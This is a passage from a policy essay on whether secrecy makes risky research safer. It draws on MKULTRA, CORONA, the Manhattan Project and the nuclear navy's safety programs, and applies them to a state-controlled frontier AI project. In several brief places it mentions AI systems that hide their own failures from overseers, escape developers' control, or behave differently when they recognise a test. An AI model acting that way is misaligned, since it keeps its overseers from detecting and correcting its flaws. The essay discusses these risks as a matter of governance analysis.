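The team also gave LSD to Frank Olson, a civilian Army employee, without telling him, and he died in a fall from a hotel window nine days later. Internal investigators found that Gottlieb's division had neglected normal precautions. Dulles sent Gottlieb a critical letter, but it did not affect Gottlieb's career, and nobody extended the investigation to the rest of the program. Joseph and Poznansky take this as evidence that managers preferred not to know. According to Maret (2018), in *Murky Projects and Uneven Information Policies*, secrecy also largely hid MKULTRA and two earlier CIA projects from the Psychological Strategy Board, a short-lived government body that coordinated psychological operations under Presidents Truman and Eisenhower.

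The program fits the model well, but the evidence has large gaps. Gottlieb never explained why he kept details from his superiors. Helms, who ranked between Gottlieb and Dulles, knew more than Dulles, but how much more is unclear. Officials who later said they would have stopped the experiments had an obvious reason to say so. The National Security Archive, which has published many of the surviving documents, notes that Helms and Gottlieb destroyed most of the original records in 1973. Joseph and Poznansky draw heavily on a biography of Gottlieb by the journalist Stephen Kinzer. In *Testimony of Stephen Kinzer* (2026), delivered to a House task force, Kinzer called MKULTRA one of the most secret government programs in American history.

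The end of the program offers some support for the idea of the honest patriot. After about a decade, Gottlieb reported that the drugs and techniques were too unpredictable to be useful in operations. The National Security Archive also credits a 1963 report by the CIA's own inspector general with making the agency's leaders reconsider tests on unwitting Americans, but both this report and Gottlieb's came after years of harm.

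CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, is a more favorable case. It began as an Air Force project whose staff could not hide pilot work from their manager, Air Force Secretary Donald Quarles. Quarles forbade them to build even a mock-up without approval and refused to start serious development. At the time, nobody had put a satellite into orbit, the administration was cutting inessential military spending, and President Eisenhower was promoting the peaceful use of space. The staff then planned to announce the project's cancellation and restart it covertly under the CIA, whose director could spend money without submitting receipts.

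This comes close to a natural experiment, since an open institution turned down an idea that succeeded in a secret one. But the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, before the covert program began, and American leaders became much keener on satellites. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as effectively a separate case. Eisenhower also approved CORONA personally, reportedly in a note on the back of an envelope, so the secrecy excluded Congress and most of the government but not the president.

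The two cases match two kinds of idea that the model predicts will need secrecy. MKULTRA promised large benefits but required scandalous research. CORONA's research was politically uncontroversial, but few people could predict whether it would work. Frontier AI research could fall into either category. Secrecy that lets a good engineer work without interference from a timid official can also let a reckless engineer escape a sensible official's oversight, and the model includes no way to get only the first effect.

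### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is harm to outsiders. Joseph and Poznansky set aside the question of who gains and who loses, partly because they think national security staff tend to have a strong sense of public service. They define k and c as the harm that the researcher and the manager expect to suffer themselves. A test subject's suffering therefore counts only if it might lead to punishment or trouble someone's conscience. Once the institution deploys an idea, effects on the nation also count, but only to the extent that they help or hinder the institution's goals.

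Suppose the pilot in the example would also do 2 units of harm to people outside the institution. The idea's expected benefit is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units, so the pilot would do society more harm than good even if the political costs were zero. Neither player's decision changes, because none of the conditions include the harm to outsiders. Secret programs have put outsiders at risk in this way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* describes official secrecy about radioactive fallout from the nuclear tests of the 1950s and 1960s as unnecessary.

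The model also assumes that an open institution and a secret one face the same costs. In practice, classification makes exposure less likely and could reduce k. If k fell from 1 to 0.5 in the example, the manager would no longer need an excuse and would order the pilot openly. The project would be more honest internally, but its experiments would be just as dangerous.

In the model, a failed pilot does no further damage because the institution drops the idea. But a test of an advanced AI system could itself cause an accident, for example if the system escaped its developers' control. The model also assumes that secret research is as informative as open research, but the historian Matthew Connelly writes in *How US Intelligence Agencies Hid Their Most Shameful Experiments* that secrecy made it much harder to vet experiments, validate their results and replicate them.

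### A few dozen judges

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo focuses on whether secret tests are reliable enough. He expects the developers of AGI to hide it for months while they use it to automate their own research and build more powerful systems. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for aligning these systems, or giving them the goals their developers intended, and for checking that the systems are aligned. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read the reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

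Kokotajlo thinks that officials would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one might leak, and that a president would lack the knowledge to judge the evidence alone. The most dangerous failures are those that lead an AI to hide them. One such failure could be catastrophic once developers have given a highly capable system broad access and responsibilities. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that its overseers believe is aligned. He estimates that opening the evidence to outsiders could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

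The value of extra reviewers depends on how hard the flaws are to find. If each reviewer has an independent 10 percent chance of spotting a flaw, thirty reviewers will find it about 96 percent of the time, and outsiders can add little. If each has a 1 percent chance, thirty will find it only 26 percent of the time, while 1,000 will almost certainly find it. Thirty colleagues with similar training and the same employer are also less independent than this calculation assumes. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest for subtle flaws that nobody yet knows how to test for.

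Kokotajlo once thought openness would be harmful because it would intensify the race to AGI, but now believes rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless. China's government would probably learn of a secret project anyway, as Stalin learned of the atomic bomb project while most of Congress did not. Kokotajlo would let outside scientists study the models, but would not publish everything and would keep the weights from terrorists.

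Readers who discussed *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* online were less sure that rivals would gain so little. One argued that published test results, access to models and employees' public comments would show other companies which research to pursue and help them attract investment. Information might also flow from careful developers to reckless ones. Another replied that people in the industry mostly already know what their competitors are doing, whereas the public can dismiss rumours as hype until a credible source confirms them. It is more plausible that competitors would already know about a breakthrough than that they would know the method behind it.

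The argument applies to secret companies as well as secret state programs, and Kokotajlo mainly has in mind a company that brings in the White House. A military takeover would make matters worse only if it admitted fewer independent reviewers than the company would have. It could admit more if the company had told nobody and the government employed many experts with security clearances.

### Errors that powerful people cherish

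*The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz 1989) explains why a secret project might ignore a flaw that its own staff had found. It distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. Open science deals with cherished errors through public argument at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, the dispute becomes a political battle, which the stronger side tends to win regardless of the evidence.

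Kantrowitz, an engineer who had run an industrial research laboratory, also thought that secrecy corrupts organisations slowly, as staff see colleagues use it to hide mistakes or defeat rival agencies and learn to do the same. A new organisation with recruits from open institutions can therefore work well in secret during an emergency. Kantrowitz believed that the United States benefited from this in the Second World War and would have done much worse with a long-established system of secrecy.

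On this view, an AI project taken over by the military or an intelligence agency might be healthiest in its first years, while its researchers still had the habits of open science. If the critical decisions came within two or three years, slow corruption might not matter much. Leaders could become attached to errors much sooner, though, since they could stake their reputations on a training method in the project's first month.

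Kantrowitz gives few examples, and the main one can be read another way. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects government communications, objected to open academic research on codes. He feared that a handful of mathematicians would alert other countries to weaknesses in their own codes. Kantrowitz infers that secret programs everywhere, including the NSA's, miss things that small open ones discover. But Inman may have thought only that foreign agencies were less capable than the NSA. The NSA seems to have known about one important code-breaking technique years before academics published it, so secret organisations can evidently stay technically strong for decades.

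The essay also measures success by military and technical progress rather than by care. If secrecy slowed the development of dangerous AI, people might have more time to make it safe. The essay's account of how errors survive does apply to care. Kantrowitz's remedy was to fund separate, unclassified research on the same scientific problems, so that public debate would not depend on rival claims about secret information.

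### The case for state discipline

Competition between companies can also make people careless, even without secrecy. A company that delays a model for more tests may lose customers, investors and staff to one that does not. A single state project has no domestic competitors. It could also pool the country's chips to gain a longer lead over foreign rivals, then use the extra time for testing. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar accept that a single project would probably reduce racing at home, and that a larger lead could reduce the pressure to race with China.

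A single project can also enforce one set of stopping rules. This matters when one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster, because each additional developer deciding separately adds to the risk. Suppose three companies discover the same danger and each has an independent 0.8 chance of stopping. The chance that all three stop is 0.8³, or about 0.51, compared with 0.8 for a single project with equally cautious leaders.

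Military organisations may also be better than companies at holding people responsible. Where a commander answers for everything that happens in a unit, even things the commander did not know about, x is close to 1. In Joseph and Poznansky's model, a researcher and manager with identical preferences then gain nothing from concealment. Such a service could keep secrets from foreign governments while requiring complete candour among its own members, as admirers of the American nuclear navy say it does. On this argument, MKULTRA is evidence against unaccountable intelligence work rather than against state control.

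State control could also limit the spread of dangerous knowledge. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued for less openness in an email that Willison (2024) quotes. He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and an AI's abilities can improve very suddenly, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. A state that controls all the leading work can stop any of those projects from publishing dangerous discoveries, whereas a company can withhold only its own.

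### Which conditions matter most

The case for a single project depends heavily on how close the foreign competition is. Its leaders could stop after a bad test if they were several years ahead, but with a lead of only a few months they would still be racing. Forethought points out that a project created to beat China might find it politically harder to pause. If China sped up in response to the project, the lead would shrink. Teams within the project might also compete for chips and favour. The country would lose the scrutiny that rival companies provide, since they have both the expertise and the motive to expose each other's failures.

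Stopping rules also work only if the people in charge hear the bad news. In the earlier illustration, suppose that open scrutiny ensures that all three companies learn of the danger, while in the secret project a warning reaches the leaders with probability r. The secret project then stops with probability 0.8r, which is higher than the chance that all three companies stop only if r is above 0.64. A disciplined service could meet that standard, but a project whose managers prefer not to know could easily miss it. The companies are also more likely to all stop if a public warning influences them all at once, or if the government can order every developer to stop. A law giving the government that power would provide a common stopping rule without a takeover.

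Much then depends on whether a project can separate information that helps people build dangerous AI from information that helps them judge whether an AI system is safe. Sutskever's argument is a reason to guard training methods and weights, but a much weaker reason to hide the results of safety tests or keep every outside scientist away from the models. The two kinds sometimes overlap, since a detailed account of how a model failed may reveal how its developers trained it. In a classified program, an official inside the program would usually decide each case, and that official may want to protect mistaken beliefs of their own.

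## History: the Manhattan Project under army secrecy

The Manhattan Project is the closest precedent for a state takeover of frontier AI. Scientists began researching atomic bombs in university laboratories. In 1942 the US Army took over the research, expanded it enormously and decided who could know about it. At its peak the project employed nearly 129,000 people, according to Tschirhart and Stockton, and most of them did not know what they were helping to make.

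### From voluntary silence to army control

Physicists tried to keep nuclear secrets before any government told them to. In early 1939 they realized that a splitting uranium atom might release neutrons that would split other atoms, and that this chain reaction could power a bomb. That spring one group tried to restrict what scientists published about chain reactions, but the silence was not fairly complete until more than a year later, according to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret*. Researchers in California who discovered plutonium in December 1940 wrote two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war, according to Bernstein's *Secrets*.

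Formal secrecy and strict compartmentalization soon replaced this self-censorship, according to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, Physics Today's review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*. In March 1942 President Roosevelt agreed to hand the work to the War Department, on condition that it could keep the project absolutely secret. General Leslie Groves took command in September. Another reason to bring in the army was that making the material for a bomb required factories that no university could build.

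Many scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. Richard Feynman was a graduate student at Princeton when the physicist Robert Wilson invited him to take part. Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that he refused, went back to his thesis for about three minutes, and then changed his mind when he considered that Hitler might get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, gives a similar reason in *Leaving the Bomb Project*.

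They feared a rival's weapon, not an attack on American laboratories. The project therefore supports the idea that fear of a rival can lead to state control, but it is weak evidence about threats of sabotage. In the best-known sabotage of the period, in February 1943, British-trained Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at a plant that supplied German nuclear researchers with heavy water. Germany's research was already under state direction, so the raid is not evidence of how a government responds to an attack on a private project.

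The American project also continued after its original motive, fear of a German bomb, was gone. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists learned in the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. American investigators found conclusive evidence in late 1944. In a reader's comment on Wellerstein's *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012), Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, says that Groves accepted by early December that there was no German bomb and tried to limit the spread of the news so that the scientists would keep working. A blog comment is weak evidence, even from an expert, but an agency that controls both a secret project and the intelligence about its rival could easily restrict such news for the same purpose. The war with Japan gave the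 project's leaders another reason to continue.

### Unsafe storage at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, compartmentalization kept workers unaware of a danger in their work. The factories there separated uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, from the more common uranium-238. Senior staff knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the people below them knew even less. The staff kept mismeasuring uranium-235, so the physicist Emilio Segrè asked to visit from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The army at first refused because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information at Los Alamos.

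Segrè insisted, and during the visit saw workers wheeling along a large bottle of uranium solution. They told him they would handle the purified uranium in the same way. Army officers knew how much uranium-235 a bomb required and that the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split uranium. Feynman says that a dangerous reaction in water takes less than a tenth as much material, and perhaps only a hundredth.

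Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium the Oak Ridge plant could safely keep together, and Feynman took the results there. He found that Segrè had missed some of the danger, including boxes stacked on both sides of the same wall. The staff could fix these problems simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and spacing the boxes further apart. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he explained them. The colonel agreed after five minutes' thought. The engineers then learned to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

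Feynman told this story to entertain an audience about thirty years later, and he exaggerates in saying that the plant would have blown up. Accidents of this kind release a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby, but they do not destroy factories. One involving uranium solution injured workers at Oak Ridge in 1958. The first reported accident at any plant occurred at a Soviet weapons plant in 1953, after roughly a decade of large-scale work. Feynman's advice may have helped prevent earlier accidents, but the plants also handled much less material in those years.

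The military hierarchy that caused the problem also allowed a quick fix, because one officer could change the rule in five minutes. But Segrè noticed the bottle only by chance, while he was at Oak Ridge to correct some measurements. The staff could not have asked for advice about the danger because they had never heard of it.

Feynman also describes a group of young army technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission for Feynman to explain the project to them, they solved nine in three months and invented better methods. Feynman had also just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising the work, which may explain some of the improvement. These figures measure the technicians' speed, not their care, although they did find a quicker way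 to correct errors.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The project's scientists also had to consider a much larger danger. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction through the atmosphere. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed experiments to rule it out. Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, calculated that the chance was very low. In a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus, he said he "didn't believe it from the first minute."

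Nobody did the experiments before the first test, known as Trinity, in July 1945. A year later Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the theoretical argument in a classified report. It rested on a ratio that they called the safety factor:

safety factor = rate at which the hot air loses energy / rate at which fusion produces it

If the ratio stays above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it and the reaction dies out. They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they used an estimate based on the size of the nuclei. Even so, the ratio was always above 1. They still called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, a purpose-built accelerator at Oak Ridge supplied the measurements, which showed that fusion was less likely than estimated. Alexander Zucker, one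 of the physicists who made them, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the team directly why the data mattered.

The scientists were right, and they had examined the problem without outside help. Teller could raise an alarming idea, and other senior physicists were free to attack it. But the same people who were building the bomb judged the remaining risk acceptable for everyone on Earth. In October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test than they would be for a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

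Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize winner who did not work in nuclear physics, raised a similar worry in a 1946 letter about a planned underwater test. He thought the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. The letter reached Groves, but it is unclear whether it changed anything.

### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Los Alamos was less careful with routine experiments. To learn how much uranium or plutonium would sustain a chain reaction, its staff brought pieces together by hand until a reaction had almost started. Robert Wilson once watched a colleague stack cubes of enriched uranium on a wooden table, with only one neutron counter to warn when to stop. The counter's power supply had burnt out. When the power came back, the counter lit up at once, and Wilson thought that a few more cubes could have been lethal. According to APS News' *May 21,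 1946* (2014), the group used none of the elaborate safety devices common at laboratories with cyclotrons, an early type of particle accelerator. Wilson complained furiously to Oppenheimer, but had to leave for the Trinity site the next day and let the matter drop.

On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone when he dropped a heavy brick onto a plutonium core. The brick reflected neutrons back into the plutonium and set off a chain reaction, and Daghlian died of radiation poisoning 25 days later. Exactly nine months after the accident, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core. He preferred to remove the spacers between two halves of a metal shell and hold the halves apart with a screwdriver. Fermi had warned him that he would be "dead within a year" if he kept doing this. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later.

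Los Alamos then stopped hands-on experiments of this kind and moved the operators to remote controls. Further experiments ran out of control in 1951, 1952, 1954 and 1957, but none seriously harmed anyone.

Haste partly explains these deaths, because the laboratory had adopted manual methods under wartime pressure. But Japan had announced its surrender before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin's came well into peacetime. Compartmentalization does not explain the deaths, since both men understood the danger. The laboratory had the authority to require remote controls after Wilson's complaint, or at least after the first death, but did so only after the second. Military control evidently did not guarantee security discipline. Wilson, who was used to stricter laboratories, saw the problem at once, which is a reason to think outside inspectors would have seen it too.

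### Objections from inside

Scientists who disagreed with the project's direction could write to their superiors, and some of their objections reached them quickly. In the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), known as the Franck Report, seven Chicago scientists warned that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years and that an arms race would follow unless countries agreed on international control. Wellerstein's *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012) explains that they wanted a demonstration of the bomb before anyone used it on a city.

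They finished the report on June 11, 1945. Within days a panel of four physicists (Fermi, Compton, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence) discussed it and replied that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. On June 21 the Interim Committee, the senior officials who handled policy on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use the weapon on Japan without warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) finds that neither body seriously considered the proposals for international control.

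The Chicago group's objection reached top officials in ten days, and many objections in open organisations have fared worse. But all four physicists on the panel held senior positions in the project, and secrecy prevented the group from seeking support from other scientists, Congress or the press.

Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then organised a petition to ask President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy scientists signed the final version, dated July 17, and Szilard sent it through official channels. Groves held it until August 1, when it went to the office of the secretary of war. Truman was in Germany, and there is no sign that he saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6.

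By late 1944 Rotblat knew that Germany had given up on a bomb, and he asked to go home. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier and accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that much of the dossier was invented. The chief conceded that it was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story about his wife, who was in Poland.

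Wellerstein also relates a more complicated version from Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, who argues that the British pushed Rotblat out because of a diplomatic quarrel with Groves over foreign scientists, since Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Both reasons may have contributed. But if Rotblat's account of the order is accurate, his colleagues never heard the argument for stopping from the one scientist who had acted on it.

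Few others at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, according to the CERN Courier. Rotblat attributed this mainly to scientific curiosity, the hope of saving American lives and, for some, fear for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. More freedom to speak might therefore have changed little.

The army's censors let staff write to their senators to complain about how the army ran the laboratory, but not to say what the laboratory was for. Feynman used this exception to write a letter describing a hole in the security fence.

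### Congress and the spies

Almost no elected official knew about the project. In 1944 the War Department briefed a handful of congressional leaders so they could approve the project's funding without debate. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

Secrecy worked better against Germany and Japan, which seem to have learned little about the project, than against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, used his own car to take secrets to Santa Fe for Soviet intelligence. Feynman, who lived in the same dormitory, once borrowed the car without suspecting anything.

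The vetting was weaker than people often suppose. Tschirhart and Stockton, for example, write that the FBI ran rigorous background checks on everyone in the project. But in a letter of November 1946 that Wellerstein reproduces, Groves admitted he had cleared some people despite considerable doubts about their loyalty, because the project needed their skills. Others had started work before there was time to finish investigating them. An emergency AI project would face the same choice between vetting people properly and hiring them quickly.

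Wellerstein guesses that the people Groves had in mind included Szilard. If so, security officers distrusted the petition's organiser and built a false case against Rotblat, while Fuchs kept his access. The officers could easily see who disagreed with the project, but a competent spy had good reason to seem loyal. Vetting that treats disagreement as a warning sign may drive out critics without finding many spies.

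### Secrecy in peacetime

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the project from the army to the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission but did not end the secrecy. The act created a legal category called restricted data, which Wellerstein's *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012) describes as new and sweeping. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using that material for power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe.

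Unlike most government information, restricted data is "born secret", meaning the law protects it from the moment it exists. The government has held that the rule applies even to ideas private citizens develop on their own. A similar law for AI would let a government control what companies and universities publish without taking them over.

The act also gave Congress a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with a right to information about all the Commission's activities. In July 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) reported that it could not describe some important work in public but did discuss it with the committee. This was far better than the wartime arrangement, and it shows that legislators can oversee a secret program if the law gives them access. They were not completely satisfied, however, and according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *To the Grave*, congressmen in a top-secret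 session after the first Soviet atomic test still resolved to press the secretary of defense for information.

The Commission's leaders tried several times between 1947 and 1950 to completely redesign the classification system, whose rules were a response to an earlier threat. Wellerstein blames their failure chiefly on a series of shocks in late 1949 and early 1950: the Soviet test, the dispute over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, and the exposure of Fuchs.

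Medical research provides the clearest evidence that officials misused this secrecy. Manhattan Project doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium to study how it spread through the body and how much was excreted. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, a senior medical officer of the wartime project, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because it revealed nothing that the rules protected. The Atomic Energy Commission refused. One of its officers warned that the report could expose the government to a "devastating lawsuit," according to *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter from the 1995 government inquiry by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. The Deseret News article *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes a 1947 memo that ordered staff to classify documents about human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

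That same year the Commission adopted strict rules for new experiments. The research had to offer some hope of helping the patient, and by November the patient had to give informed consent in writing. Officials barely circulated these rules among the researchers they funded, but used them to decide which old experiments to make public. The seventeen plutonium injections doctors had already given all broke both rules, so the records stayed secret. A later report on the injections, which became the basis for widely used plutonium safety procedures, was closed to the public until 1971.

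These documents are unusually strong evidence because officials wrote down their motives at the time. *National Security and Governmental Prestige*, another chapter from the inquiry, accepts that some of the secrecy was justified and finds that agencies had rarely classified the very existence of human radiation research since about 1950. But it also finds that a ban on misuse was not enough. Presidential orders had restricted classification to national security since 1951, yet in the early 1970s officials reportedly still cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the injections. The committee recommended special protections for people whom secret research puts at risk, and better records so that the public could eventually learn what happened.

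### Where the likeness to AI fails

Nobody built an atomic bomb in the open, so we cannot tell whether a less secret project would have been safer. The most useful comparisons are within the project, such as Oak Ridge before and after Feynman's visit. The project already employed people who understood the danger there and could explain it in one meeting. AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a model will become dangerous. Letting an AI project's staff talk to one another might not be enough if the person who could spot the problem worked outside the project. Unlike uranium, an AI model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

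Other differences strengthen the case for secrecy. The Soviet Union had detailed information from its spies by 1945 but still had to find uranium and build factories, and it did not test a bomb until August 1949. A country that stole an AI model's weights could run the model as soon as it had enough suitable chips. AI developers also give the public access to their models, and Sella Nevo of RAND told Tschirhart and Stockton that there is no reliable way to put a model online and ensure nobody can extract its weights.

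A military AI project would also find it harder to recruit than the Manhattan Project did. The army took over a field with almost no private industry, during a war that many scientists badly wanted to win. AI researchers who disliked the secrecy could more easily leave for a private company, and that option would give them some influence over how the project treated them. But if the most cautious people left first, as Rotblat did, the project would lose the staff most likely to object.

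## History: safety discipline in the nuclear navy and the nuclear arsenal

The American nuclear navy is the best historical evidence that a secretive military program can stay careful for decades. It has run reactors close to where its sailors sleep since the 1950s and reports no reactor accident. Los Alamos, by contrast, kept testing bomb cores by hand until the tests had killed two scientists. The nuclear arsenal's record is more mixed. None of its weapons has produced an accidental nuclear explosion, but at least one came close, and officials left some known faults uncorrected for more than a decade.

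### How Naval Reactors works

In 1948, Hyman Rickover, a navy engineer who later became an admiral, set up the program now called Naval Reactors to build nuclear engines for warships. He ran it for almost 34 years, until he retired in 1982. That year, President Reagan signed an order preserving the powers of the post, and Congress later put them into law. The director serves for eight years, holds the rank of four-star admiral, and has authority in both the navy and the Department of Energy. Most military officers change posts much more often, so they rarely have to deal with the consequences of their decisions about equipment that lasts for decades.

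The fleet operates the ships, but Naval Reactors controls reactor design, training, repair and disposal. It also sets the reactors' operating limits, so a captain who is anxious to finish a mission cannot relax the safety rules.

In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* (2003), Bowman, then the program's director, described its methods to Congress. He personally interviewed and chose every headquarters engineer and every officer who entered the program. About 50 people reported directly to him, and the captains of nuclear ships also had to report regularly on their reactors. Since 1949 the director had received a copy of every recommended action before it went out. When a small fault appeared, staff had to ask who was responsible, which other ships might have the same fault, and what the worst outcome could be. If they disagreed about what to do, they presented both sides to the director.

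Rickover believed that responsibility "can only reside and inhere in a single individual" and that someone who delegated a task remained just as responsible for it. In Joseph and Poznansky's model of secret research, managers avoid finding out what is happening because ignorance protects them from blame. A director who has to answer for everything and receives constant reports does not have that protection.

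Outside review is a weaker part of the system. Bowman testified that a small safety analysis section kept in touch with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors. The commission and its expert advisers have reviewed naval designs, but they can only advise, because naval reactors do not need a licence. Bowman also said that staff could dissent without fear of reprisal, but as director he is not the best source on that.

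By 2003 the program had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident. If accidents happened at a constant rate of r per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be:

chance of no accidents = e^(−5,500r)

This chance falls below 5 percent once r exceeds about 1 in 1,800, so the record is good evidence that the true rate was lower than that. At a rate of 1 in 1,800, the 103 reactors Bowman was responsible for would have an accident about every 18 years. The record alone cannot show that the risk was much smaller.

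### Thresher and SUBSAFE

The care that Rickover's program took with reactors did not extend to the rest of the submarine. On April 10, 1963, USS Thresher, the first of a new class, sank during a deep test dive off New England with all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that the navy believes a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. Ice probably blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine to the surface.

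Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. The submarine went to sea even though 14 percent of the tested joints were below standard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were.

Less than two months after the sinking, the navy created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep water out and allow a submarine to recover from flooding. Before the navy certifies a submarine, it requires written proof that the design, materials, construction and testing meet the rules. Workers sign a record of each job, and the navy does not certify work without one. Anyone who later opens a certified system has to document and sign for that too. Auditors inspect both the submarines and the organisations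 that build and repair them.

Three separate offices share authority over SUBSAFE. One sets the technical requirements, another manages construction, cost and schedule, and a third audits compliance. A manager who is running late cannot waive a requirement without approval from the engineers who set it.

Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by the time Sullivan testified, but it lost only one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men and did not have SUBSAFE certification. The comparison exaggerates the program's effect, because the earlier period includes much more primitive boats. Sullivan thought that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss of Scorpion, but NAVSEA, the navy's ship engineering command, describes the cause as unknown. In The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure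 that it does not happen* (2013), two officers said that SUBSAFE was critical to the safe return of USS San Francisco, which hit an undersea mountain in 2005.

Even this program became less strict over time. In the mid-1980s, after a series of equipment failures, a senior review group found that past success had made people complacent and they had begun to treat requirements as goals. The navy had already created a more independent audit office in 1985. The navy also trains staff every year on the loss of Thresher and plays them a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

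Secrecy does not seem to have prevented the navy from learning from the accident. According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, the navy's inquiry filled twelve secret volumes with evidence, but Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy investigated too and published a report of nearly 200 pages. The people who design and build submarines also have a personal reason to be careful, since many of them go along on the first trials, and seventeen of the dead on Thresher were civilians.

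### Why investigators recommended the navy's methods to NASA

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. Over 22 years, managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and during Columbia's last flight they decided they did not need pictures of the damage. NASA's safety offices got their money from the programs they were supposed to check.

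NASA is a civilian agency that works largely in public. Outside reviewers had warned it since the Challenger accident of 1986 that its safety staff lacked independence, but it had not fixed the problem. Openness was evidently not enough to make NASA careful, which gives some support to those who put more trust in military discipline.

The Board cited Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE as models mainly because both keep technical decisions about safety away from managers responsible for cost and schedule. It also praised their training and how they treat disagreement. If nobody objects to a proposal at Naval Reactors, managers have to look for objections themselves. Since 1996, Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, while NASA did not use its own accidents to train new engineers in this way.

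The Board's third model was closer to outside review. The Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded non-profit research centre, checks Air Force rockets from the design stage onwards and certifies that they are ready to launch. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for these launches, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones. Differences in the rockets may explain part of the gap, but the example shows that a military program can give a separate body of experts full access to its work.

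NASA was studying the navy before the Columbia accident. According to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003), a joint team completed its first report on SUBSAFE on December 20, 2002, less than a month before Columbia's launch, which was too little time for NASA to absorb the navy's habits. Rickover warned visitors against picking out one feature of the program as the key to its success, because each depended on all the others. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) are sceptical for another reason, arguing in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the lessons researchers have drawn from unusually reliable organisations are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

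### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

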